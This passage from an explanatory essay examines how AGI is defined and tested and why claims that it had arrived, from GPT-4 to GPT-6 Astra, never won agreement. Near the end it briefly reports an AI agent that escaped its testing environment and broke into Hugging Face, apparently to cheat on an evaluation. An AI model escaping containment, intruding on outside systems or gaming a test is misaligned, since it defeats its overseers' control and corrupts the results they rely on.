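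Progress on the list is uneven. OpenAI has used Astra to put a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow into computer-checkable form, which is evidence of progress on the last task. ARC-AGI-3 is a simplified version of the video-game task. The scientific task requires "little or no human involvement", so the judges might not accept the recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician guided. Two careful readers could disagree about almost any candidate for the book and screenplay tasks.

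Forecasting sites need rules that settle such disputes. Metaculus has a long-running question on when the first general AI system will appear, and a single system must meet four conditions:

- It passes a two-hour Turing test in which expert judges try to expose it and can send images and audio as well as text.
- It assembles a detailed scale model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions, using whatever robot hardware it needs.
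- It averages at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from 57 subjects, with no subject below 75%.
- It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

The event happens only once all four conditions are met, so a forecast for this question is largely a forecast of when the hardest one will be met. That may well be the toy car, given the trouble that simulated robots had with laundry. The date would then have little to do with what matters to someone who thinks AGI is purely a matter of the mind.

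Under the rules, a confident and credible statement from the developers that their system could pass all four tests is enough, even if nobody runs them all. If people dispute the statement, the person who wrote the question and two AI experts vote on it. Metaculus also has a question on "weakly general" AI, with easier conditions. One is passing a conversation test of the kind used for the silver medal in the now defunct Loebner Prize.

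### Which tests has anyone run?

The AGI Society published its comparison a week after Astra's release, in response to technology executives' statements that AGI had arrived. Its table matches each proposed test with the best evidence about Astra. Diario TI explains that the society separated direct evaluations of Astra from results for earlier models, from estimates, and from abilities for which it found no comparable test. The society concluded that the published evidence did not yet show that Astra was AGI.

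ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest case of a direct evaluation by an outside organisation. For the Turing test and the Lovelace test, the society had to rely on earlier GPT models. Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed the Lovelace test in 2001 with hand-written programs in mind. To pass it, a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it. The designers of a neural network can seldom explain any particular output in detail, so the test may have become too easy to be useful.

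Putting the society's findings together with the robot and freelance results gives this picture:

| Test | Evidence from 2026 models | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Direct results for several models | A score that would count as AGI |
| Employment test | Freelance projects only | Physical jobs, and whole jobs of any kind |
| Coffee test | Other chores in unfamiliar homes | Reliable coffee-making |
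| Levels of AGI | Many separate benchmarks | An agreed list of tasks |
| Marcus and Brundage's list | Some of the ten tasks | The judges' verdict, due after 2027 |
| Robot student | Exam-style benchmarks | A degree |
| Turing-AGI test | Other tests of office work | The secret, multi-day trial |

A missing result doesn't count as a failure. Astra might do well in a call centre, but a good benchmark score doesn't establish that it would. The society also warns against adding together the abilities of different systems. An internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra produced the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, and Astra only formalised and checked it. Crediting Astra with the discovery treats the abilities of the company's whole range of models as those of one general machine.

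Some tests go unused because they work poorly when tried. In 2010, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a universal test meant to put part of Legg and Hutter's theoretical definition into practice. It generates interactive environments automatically and adjusts their difficulty to the subject, so in principle it could examine a person, an animal or a machine. When Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tried a simplified prototype in 2011, a basic learning program scored about as well as the human volunteers.

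The more common obstacle is practical. ARC Prize could publish Astra's results on the day of its release because software runs the games and counts the moves. Ng's test would take days of a judge's time for each job, and a convincing coffee test would need access to dozens of strangers' kitchens. Goertzel's student test would take three or four years. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before researchers could repeat a five-minute Turing test on it, so a model that began Goertzel's test today would probably be withdrawn before finishing.

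## What happened when people said that AGI had arrived?

Many people have announced that AGI exists without waiting for such tests. The first claim to attract wide attention was about GPT-4 in March 2023, and the most prominent was about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. None of these claims won general agreement. For several years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft also gave the arrival of AGI legal consequences, but the companies rewrote it before OpenAI declared AGI under it.

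### Sparks, a joke and an essay

Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. They had tested an early version of the model and concluded that it could reasonably count as an early, still incomplete AGI. They used a definition of intelligence that 52 psychologists had endorsed in 1994, which includes reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and learning from experience. An AGI would have these abilities at or above human level.

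Much of the evidence in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" came from tasks that the Microsoft researchers had invented, since GPT-4 might have seen the questions in standard benchmarks during training. They asked it to draw a unicorn in a programming language meant for technical diagrams, and to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It proposed arranging the eggs in a square on the book and resting the laptop on top. The researchers also described weaknesses, including poor planning and an inability to learn from experience, so GPT-4 fell short of their own definition of AGI. They admitted that their approach was subjective and informal.

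Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told *The New York Times* that big companies were using the format of a research paper for publicity. Outsiders couldn't repeat the tests on the same version of GPT-4 because OpenAI never released it. Even so, Aguilera Briones observes that people largely agreed about what GPT-4 had done but argued about whether it counted as general intelligence.

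OpenAI's staff began using GPT-4 in about August 2022. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says it struck him in the first week that a machine he had long dreamed of was now real, and that he expected it to transform the world over several years. But OpenAI's staff misjudged which release the public would notice. The company released ChatGPT that November with a weaker model, partly to get its systems ready for GPT-4. About 200 people had tried ChatGPT before the release, and OpenAI had needed to pay them to do it.

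In September 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that AGI had been achieved internally. He soon edited the comment to say that he was joking, and that nobody would announce AGI in a Reddit comment.

The next serious claim came in October 2023, when Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, published "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" in the magazine *Noema*. They based their case on the generality of the leading models, which could discuss almost any topic, perform many kinds of task, handle images as well as text, work in many languages, and pick up new tasks from instructions or a few examples. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was very slow by later standards but that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. They expected the models of 2023 to get the same recognition in a few decades.

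The lack of an exact definition of AGI weakens the comparison. Mathematicians have one for a general-purpose computer, so historians can check whether ENIAC met it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also said that other people were reluctant to agree because of scepticism about measurement, loyalty to rival theories of AI, a belief that humans are special, and worry about the economic consequences. Some critics may well have had these motives, but that wouldn't make them wrong. Gary Marcus rejected the essay on his blog. A month later, Morris and colleagues at DeepMind placed the same generation of chatbots at the "Emerging" level of their grid, a rating that both sides could cite in their favour.

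### "AGI day"

OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 16 April 2025. The economist Tyler Cowen asked on his blog that day whether this was "AGI day", and said he seriously thought it was. He didn't define AGI, and he dismissed benchmarks. He suggested that readers ask o3 a lot of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He didn't expect much to happen as a result, because people would need a long time to learn to use it properly and investors already knew that AI was improving quickly.

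Cowen's test accurately describes the way many people form an opinion about AGI, but it can't settle an argument because the answer depends on what each person expected beforehand. For example, someone who had imagined HAL or Skynet would have been disappointed by o3.

Four days later Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, proposed the term "jagged AGI". From a single request, o3 had come up with slogans for an online cheese shop, picked the best, written a marketing and financial plan, designed a logo and built a mock website in under two minutes. Mollick also gave it an altered version of an old riddle, in which a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy because he is her son. In his version the surgeon says they can operate, so there is nothing to explain. o3 still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. Mollick thought o3 was superhuman in enough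 areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that they would need expertise to know when to trust it.

OpenAI didn't take up either suggestion. When it launched GPT-5 that August, Altman told reporters that the model still lacked something important, because it did not keep learning from what it came across after release, as he felt an AGI should.

### Two answers in *Nature*

In February 2026 *Nature* published an essay by Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, who argued that language models already had human-level general intelligence. They said general intelligence doesn't require perfection or expertise in everything, since no human has either. Their evidence included the models' success in the Turing test and performance on expert problems.

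Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus replied in the same journal and published a longer version on Marcus's blog. They argue, among other things, that Chen and colleagues changed the meaning of AGI. In their account, the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments, and people later weakened it by equating it with benchmark scores or economically useful work. But Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about replacing people in industrial and military work, so an economic test is as old as the term itself.

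They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years, which they find hard to reconcile with general intelligence. Acemoglu made this forecast before the models of 2026 existed. It also depends on how firms use AI, and they can be slow to adopt a capable system.

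Third, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that behaviour isn't enough to show intelligence, and that how the models reach their answers also matters. In a classic experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then sort pictures they had never seen, but few psychologists would credit them with abstract reasoning. This argument is hard to reconcile with Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which the three also rely on and which is purely about behaviour.

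Their best evidence is about behaviour, not inner workings. In a comparison of how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources, the two often gave the same verdict. But when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people frequently held back, while the models tended to answer with confidence even if the material included warnings of uncertainty. A test of general intelligence could check for this difference, and developers could fix it in a newer model.

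### Huang's billion-dollar company

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train and run AI models. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2026, Fridman suggested defining AGI as a system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion, and asked Huang whether that was five, ten or twenty years away. Huang replied that the time was now, and that "we've achieved AGI".

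Huang read this standard loosely, pointing out that Fridman hadn't said the company had to last. He suggested that an AI agent might make a simple app that billions of people used for a while at 50 cents each, after which the business would fold. On this reading, a single lucky product would be enough. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. No AI had yet built even the short-lived kind of company, so Huang was describing something he thought possible. Nvidia carried on as before, the argument over AGI continued, and Huang made a second declaration less than six months later.

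### September 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Information Age reports that Brockman told a press briefing it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to Astra. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* quotes more of the briefing from the news site Axios. Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left the judgment to his listeners. He added that for him personally, "I do think we're there", and finished with "Welcome to the AGI era."

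Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, pointed out the next morning that Brockman was making a claim about history, not saying that OpenAI had measured AGI and that Astra had passed. Bauschard, who writes about education, compared it to saying that the smartphone era began with a phone that lacked most of the features phones have now. He himself called Astra "proto-AGI". The comparison is fair to Brockman, because eras often have vague beginnings. But nobody could check the claim in September, because Brockman was predicting how people would speak in about 2028, much as Turing had once predicted how they would speak in 2000.

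As evidence, Brockman posted that Astra had "saturated" ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that players must work out without instructions. He also stressed that Astra could use a computer as a person does, often much faster, to fill in forms and work through spreadsheets and web pages. Tech Trenches noticed that neither the announcement nor the accompanying safety document gave Astra's score on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of economically valuable tasks. GDPval covers 44 occupations and is closer to the charter's definition of AGI than OpenAI's other tests are. Neither a good score nor a missing one would settle whether Astra was AGI, but GDPval was the obvious test to check because the charter defines AGI in terms of work.

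Brockman was franker in the Stratechery interview, which he recorded before the launch. He said that he and his colleagues had imagined a moment when everyone would agree that AGI had arrived, but "it hasn't played out like that at all." People had their own definitions, he said, and AGI had turned out to be blurry.

Brockman's interviewer thought that AGI had something to do with learning continuously, the ability Altman had found missing in GPT-5. Brockman replied that what matters is whether a system can learn from its user and adapt. He considered how it does so a detail, and he thought models had gone surprisingly far just by writing notes to themselves. Astra scored much lower on ARC-AGI-3 when it had only its notes to rely on, which gives some reason to doubt that notes are enough.

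Huang posted that "AGI has arrived" on Monday 7 September. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, mentions that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. According to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, Brockman passed the message on and added that the AGI era was beginning, whether people dated it to Astra, its predecessor or its successor. Four days earlier, he had leaned towards dating it to Astra.

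Marcus complained that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition, and called the post an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He proposed his own ten-point definition and thought Astra met one or two of the points. Toby Walsh, the Australian AI researcher, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Walsh's objection is easier to check than most, since anyone can look for such a task. It resembles François Chollet's idea that AGI will be here once people can no longer think of such tasks.

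Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to OpenAI's definitions more than to the model. What counts as "economically valuable work" depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and she asked why it should set the threshold for intelligence. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what, and with what tools. She didn't think Astra was AGI, but her reason, that no definition was stable enough to judge it by, would also prevent anyone from showing that it wasn't.

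The outside testers ARC Prize and the AGI Society were also cautious, and both declined to call Astra AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quoted researchers who thought the best ARC-AGI-3 score owed too much to OpenAI's own software. The article also reported that OpenAI had abandoned the release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. No public authority helped decide whether Astra was AGI. Brockman had referred to an American government review of the model, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, notes that the review is voluntary and that Europe has no check before release.

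On a podcast recorded before Brockman's remarks, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", but also said it was "sort of" here, or at least close. Asked how significant a declaration of AGI would be, he said it wouldn't matter, since people at OpenAI talk much more about a continuous climb towards superintelligence.

Public reaction is harder to judge. Pollsters mostly ask whether people worry about AI, use it, or want the government to slow it down. In 2023, Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues surveyed American adults on a related question and found that one in five believed some AI systems were already sentient. Most definitions of AGI don't require sentience, the capacity to feel, so the result doesn't show how many people thought AGI had arrived. It does suggest that a fair number of people form beliefs about machines without any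 announcement.

### Arrival as a clause in a contract

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a much more practical reason to decide whether AGI existed. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. This implied that Microsoft would have no right to AGI itself.

At first the decision belonged to OpenAI's board. VentureBeat reported in 2023 that the six directors of the non-profit parent company would determine when OpenAI had "attained AGI", using the charter's definition. The resulting system would then fall outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms, even though Microsoft had invested billions of dollars. Control of the decision changed hands quickly that November, when five of the six directors left the board in the dispute over its dismissal of Altman.

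The charter's definition was too loose for a contract of this size, and the companies apparently agreed on another. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors. Under a 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

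Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* described this as weird, and it is a weird way to define intelligence. A machine that proved great theorems and gave them away would not qualify, but a much less intelligent one might if it sold enough advertising. The definition makes more sense as a contract term. The early investors wanted their returns before OpenAI could walk away, and the clause used the word AGI for the point at which it could. Someone still had to judge whether OpenAI had reached that point, because its systems only had to be *able* to generate the profits, and it didn't have to have earned them yet.

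Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that AGI had been reached, according to Fortune (2025). On 28 October, Microsoft (2025) announced new terms under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration by OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* pointed out that nobody outside knew who would sit on the panel or what criteria they would use. In a joint statement that Microsoft published in February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been reached were unchanged, but they still didn't publish either.

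They rewrote the contract again on 27 April 2026:

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030 regardless of technical progress, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | Ended |
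| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| Verification of AGI | By the expert panel | Not mentioned |

Press accounts differ on whether the panel survived, and the companies' announcements don't quite settle it. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published the same terms, with no reference to AGI or a panel, and neither company said it had abolished one. But the payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and the exclusive rights that AGI would have ended are already gone. Of the published terms, a verdict could still affect only Microsoft's access to research methods, if that part of the old agreement remains in force.

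At the Astra briefing, Brockman said that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", according to Axios. If that is right, the panel may still formally exist, but nothing depends on its decisions. Willison had already written on the day of the April announcement that the clause appeared to be dead. The clause had lasted almost seven years, and OpenAI never publicly used it.

### Who gains from a declaration, and who from a denial?

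Nvidia's interest is the simplest, because customers have a strong reason to buy more of its chips if they believe that AGI runs on them. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* makes this point. According to UNIAN's *Глава Nvidia заявив, що людство увійшло в епоху AGI*, Nvidia had reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion in August, more than double that of a year earlier, and $89 billion of it came from data centres.

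OpenAI was valued at more than $852 billion and preparing to go public when Brockman spoke. Walsh agreed with Altman that AGI was an irrelevant marketing term, but said it wasn't so meaningless to OpenAI, which has to "achieve" it to keep raising money.

Tech Trenches emphasises the 129 days between the April contract and Brockman's welcome to the AGI era. OpenAI's incentives don't fit very well with the idea that it was waiting for the clause to go. Between October 2025 and April 2026, a verified declaration would have saved OpenAI money by ending its payments to Microsoft. The new contract removed that reward, but it also removed the obstacles, since a claim no longer had to satisfy a panel and Microsoft no longer stood to lose by it. That may be why Brockman could speak so loosely. Under the earlier terms, if OpenAI's president had told reporters that "we're there", lawyers on both sides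 would have asked whether he had made a declaration.

Microsoft used to benefit from denying that AGI had arrived. In February 2025 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that a company announcing its own AGI milestone was engaged in "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that he would rather look at economic growth. He may have been sincere, but at the time OpenAI could still cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's best technology by announcing such a milestone.

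OpenAI's charter gives its leaders a reason to deny that a rival has built AGI. It promises that if another project that is careful about safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. Calling OpenAI's own model AGI would not trigger the promise.

The sceptics have something at stake as well. Marcus has spent years arguing that language models won't lead to general intelligence, and he will lose a bet with Miles Brundage if AI does well enough by the end of 2027. An organisation that designs tests for AGI has more work to do if nobody has reached it. These interests are much smaller than Nvidia's, and they don't make anyone's argument wrong. But they are a reason to prefer claims that an outsider can check, such as Walsh's bet on the eight-year-old,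 to a bare yes or no from either side.

### Fixing the definition first

In his 2026 paper, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones argues that people should settle what a claim means, and who gets to decide that, before they debate whether it is true. The title plays on the usual sense of "alignment", which is making a machine conform to human values. The paper offers a procedure for examining existing definitions of AGI rather than a new definition. The procedure is meant for governments and other bodies that have to use definitions written by somebody else.

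The procedure starts with an assessor scoring a definition against five criteria for how well it can settle disputes, which exposes its hidden assumptions. For a definition such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", the assessor has to ask which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. The second part is an audit of who wrote the definition, who stands to gain from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify the result, and who may revise it later. Aguilera Briones compares a definition written by an AI company to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. The standard might be technically sound, but people would be right to be suspicious of it.

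One explanation for why the argument never ends draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who held that some words, such as "art" or "democracy", stay in dispute because they praise a thing as well as describe it. If "intelligence" is such a word, better evidence about machines won't produce agreement on its own. The claims that AGI had arrived fit this prediction fairly well, since the replies to them hardly changed between GPT-4 and Astra even though the models improved enormously.

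He has not shown that the procedure works in practice, and says that other people need to try it independently. But the audit is easy enough to run on the claims of 2026. Huang's second declaration fails immediately because it contains no definition to examine. The contract of October 2025 does better because it named an independent certifier. However, the two companies that wrote the definition stood to gain or lose from it and were free to revise the terms, and outsiders couldn't verify a verdict because the criteria were secret.

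They did so after six months. OpenAI and Microsoft had done roughly what Aguilera Briones recommends, fixing a definition and a procedure before anyone claimed to have met the definition, and billions of dollars depended on the answer. When they wanted more certainty in their business, they rewrote the contract so that its main payments no longer depended on AGI. A definition that a government adopted in law would be harder to drop, but legislators would first have to agree on one, with Nvidia, OpenAI and Marcus all giving them their views.

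## Why might AGI arrive without a recognised moment?

Greg Brockman of OpenAI had imagined a moment when everyone would agree that AGI had arrived, but that moment never came. By 2024, his colleague Sam Altman had stopped expecting one. "I no longer think [AGI is] like a moment in time," Altman said in an interview that Scientific American quotes. He told the interviewer that the two of them, Altman and the interviewer, would probably not agree on the month, or even the year, that AGI arrived.

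People who expect an arrival of this kind usually give several reasons at once. Taken separately, there are five:

1. The concept of AGI is vague, so some systems are neither clearly AGI nor clearly short of it.
2. Ability is jagged, so a machine reaches human level at some tasks years before others.
3. Progress comes in small steps, with no obvious break between one system and the next.
4. Effects on the economy and society lag behind ability.
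5. Observers adapt as they go, so each new system surprises them less than it would have a few years earlier.

None of these is enough by itself. For example, even with a vague concept of AGI, people would recognise its arrival if machines went overnight from playing chess to doing everything.

### Five abilities, ten points a year

An invented example shows how some of these reasons work together. A machine has five abilities, each scored as a percentage of a skilled adult's level, and everyone agrees on how to do the scoring. The scores start at 120, 100, 80, 50 and 10, and each rises by 10 points a year.

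| Year | Scores | Abilities at 100 or more | Average | Average if scores above 100 count as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120, 100, 80, 50, 10 | 2 | 72 | 68 |
| 2 | 140, 120, 100, 70, 30 | 3 | 92 | 80 |
| 3 | 150, 130, 110, 80, 40 | 3 | 102 | 84 |
| 5 | 170, 150, 130, 100, 60 | 4 | 122 | 92 |
| 9 | 210, 190, 170, 140, 100 | 5 | 162 | 100 |

AGI arrives in year 2 if it means reaching 100 in most abilities, in year 3 if it means an average of 100, and in year 9 if it means 100 in every ability. If scores above 100 count only as 100, the average doesn't reach 100 until year 9 either, because strengths can no longer make up for weaknesses. The arrival dates span seven years even though no trend jumps and nobody disputes the scores.

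The spread comes from jaggedness and gradual progress together. A machine with the same average but no jaggedness would start at 72 in every ability and meet all four definitions in year 3. A jagged machine would also meet them all at once if a breakthrough added 90 points to every ability in a single year.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, expects big gaps between the dates when AI meets the various definitions of AGI, because the abilities of real systems are so uneven, or "jagged". If AI had progressed from mouse to chimp to human, or from preschooler to PhD graduate, it might have met those definitions at roughly the same time.

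Faster progress would narrow those gaps. In the example, the third ability has 20 points to gain and the weakest has 90, so the time between "most" and "every" is 70 points divided by the yearly gain. It is seven years at 10 points a year, three and a half at 20, and one at 70. A long argument about dates is therefore likely only if progress is fairly slow or one ability lags badly. If the weakest ability gained only 5 points a year, "every ability" would not be met until year 18.

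### Inside the cloud

The scores in the example are exact, but real scores are not. The philosopher Toby Ord described the problem of vagueness in March 2026, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He imagines hikers who see a distant mountain rising through the clouds and talk about how wonderful it would be to stand inside a cloud or look down on one. Hours into the climb, they notice a faint haze and wonder whether they are in the cloud yet. The mist gradually thickens until they can see only a few metres ahead. Later it thins, and eventually they all agree that they are above the cloud. They were certainly inside it at some point, but no single step took them into it. Ord compares AGI to the cloud and superintelligence to the clear air above.

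He uses the comparison to defend vague terms. The hikers were right to rope themselves together for the climb through the cloud and to take cameras for the view above it, even though nobody could have said where the cloud began. He thinks ideas like AGI help people plan from a distance, but help much less once people are in the haze. By March he thought it was "already getting a bit misty". He would set the bar somewhat higher than the *Nature* essay that counted current models as AGI, but he accepted that this was debatable.

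Toner also calls AGI a fuzzy cloud, but she wants people to drop the term. She imagines three people who think they are discussing the same thing. One means o3 with access to tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a conscious machine that works exactly like a human brain. She thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, because ChatGPT was already general in a way that earlier systems were not, though it was below human level in most respects. She and Ord agree that the term was useful when AGI was far off, and differ mainly about whether it is still worth using.

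Ord's hikers all agree in the end, a point that people who appeal to vagueness tend to omit. If machines keep improving, there should come a year when hardly anyone doubts that AGI exists and only its arrival date is disputed. The comparison also makes the problem look simpler than it is. Visibility is a single quantity, so the hikers could settle the matter by agreeing to call anything under 50 metres "cloud". People setting a threshold for AGI would also have to decide which abilities to measure and how to combine them.

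### Altman's smooth curve

The best-known account of an arrival in small steps is Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. It begins with the claim that humanity is "past the event horizon". An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and if the black hole is very large, a traveller could cross the boundary without noticing anything special. Altman expected superintelligence to bring enormous changes in the 2030s, but thought that living through them would feel "impressive but manageable". He wrote that the singularity happens "bit by bit", because exponential progress looks vertical when facing forwards and flat when looking back.

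He is right about the mathematics. If a quantity doubles every year, next year's gain always equals everything achieved so far, and last year's gain was only half as large. This is true at every point on the curve, so no point stands out as the start of the steep part.

Real progress has been less smooth. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, rose sharply within six months of its launch. This didn't produce agreement that AGI had arrived, because other abilities had not improved as suddenly. The argument for an unrecognised arrival therefore still holds if sudden gains come in one ability at a time, but it would fail if most abilities made such gains together.

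Altman's essay also describes how observers adapt. People are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph or make a medical diagnosis, and soon they wonder when it will write a beautiful novel or find the cure. He writes that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes." Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* reports that, at a conference in December 2026, he said he expected a similar shift. He recalled that at the start of the year few people had expected AI to tackle the hardest problems in mathematics, and predicted that expectations would have "totally changed" by the end of 2027.

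Familiarity is the weakest of the five reasons. People quickly got used to Moon landings, but they didn't forget that the first was in July 1969. Getting used to AGI can keep its arrival from being recognised only if people also keep raising their standard for it, and written terms like those of Kurzweil and Kapor's bet prevent that.

Altman's own remarks show how hard it is to say where the haze begins:

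- In December 2024 he guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". Alex Heath reported in *The Verge* that he also thought many of the safety concerns did not belong to the moment when AGI arrives.
- A year later he proposed on a podcast that everyone agree that AGI "kinda went whooshing by". Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes him describing a "fuzzy period" in which people differ about whether anyone has built it. He wanted to move on to superintelligence, which he suggested defining as a system that could do a better job as president of the United States than any person, even a person with AI to help.
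- In July 2026 he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and added, "This is the moment." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasts this with the gradual change in his essay. On another show, according to VICE's *What Is 'The Singularity' and Should You Be Afraid?*, he placed humanity only on the "eve" of it.
- In November 2026 an interviewer asked whether OpenAI's AI could already improve itself. He replied that, as with AGI, it was hard to draw a clear line, and that nobody could simply say there had been no AGI before and now suddenly there was. A Chinese report, 金融界's *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026), explains that a clip of this answer then spread as an announcement that OpenAI had achieved AGI.

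AGI and the singularity are different things, so these statements don't all contradict one another. But his statements about the singularity alone are inconsistent. In 2025 he said humanity was past the event horizon, and in 2026 he said both that it was on the eve of the singularity and that the moment had arrived. He knows more about OpenAI's models than almost anyone, so inside knowledge evidently isn't enough to determine a date. He may just speak loosely in interviews, so this is only modest evidence that no date exists.

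### "AGI is not a milestone"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the fullest case for an unrecognised arrival in a May 2025 essay. Tyler Cowen and Ethan Mollick had just described o3 as a kind of AGI, while others saw only a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor asked why, if AGI is so momentous, it shouldn't be obvious when somebody has built it. They answered that AGI marks no break in what AI systems can do or in how they affect the world, and that businesses and governments would have no reason to do anything differently if a company declared that it had built AGI.

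Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect AGI to be as obvious as the atomic bomb or to change the world as quickly, though many people do. A nuclear explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb had immediate effects, helping to end a war and changing relations between the great powers.

To explain why AGI will be hard to observe, they find a flaw in each kind of definition:

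- **Effects on the world.** Narayanan and Kapoor say that the definition in OpenAI's charter describes the world rather than the system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, which they think people should not and will not do. No laboratory test could settle the question, and until firms use AI everywhere, nobody will know what it could have done.
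- **Inner workings.** These are hard to observe, and tests of behaviour are a poor substitute, because developers can build systems that pass without having the humanlike qualities the tests were meant to reveal. Jagged systems may also transform society long before they resemble people in every way.
- **Behaviour in tests.** Developers can improve scores on a benchmark without making a system useful.

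They also reject the idea that people will know AGI when they see it, because people reacted so differently to o3. They guess that people judge a system by imagining it in different kinds of work, and that the gap between general ability and a useful product varies enormously among them. For example, nobody had yet released a useful AI agent for booking travel, though the job seems trivial to a person.

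They argue that AGI would not have immediate effects because diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, is slow. Companies have to develop products, train their staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to change laws. This took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. Even during the Industrial Revolution, they write, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and was remarkable for how long it continued. People also move to work that machines have not yet taken over, so the tasks that count as economically valuable keep changing.

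They also don't expect a sudden shift in world power, because knowledge of how to build AI spreads quickly between countries. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. They conclude that a system's effects are still undecided on the day of its release, so people can meaningfully judge whether it was AGI only in retrospect.

### How well does the case hold up?

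Even the atomic bomb was secret at first. After the first test in July 1945, the American military told newspapers that an ammunition store had exploded, and the public learned the truth only three weeks later, when the United States bombed Hiroshima. The people who cause an event can be certain it has happened while everyone else is unaware of it.

Even the people responsible for an AI system can fail to recognise what it has done. In July 2026 an AI agent running on OpenAI's models escaped from its testing environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on an evaluation. According to TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI took several more days to work out that the intruder was its own agent. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion for a different reason from theirs,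 since the event was abrupt and people still failed to recognise it.

The objection to testing a machine's ability to do a job has weakened since 2025. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on freelance projects, which gives some evidence about paid work before firms adopt a system, though it can't show whether AI could run a clinic or manage a factory.

If AGI spread slowly, its arrival would be hard to date only for people who define it by its effects. Thomas Edison's company opened a commercial power station in New York in 1882. American factories got most of the benefit of electric motors in the 1920s, but the station's opening was still easy to date.

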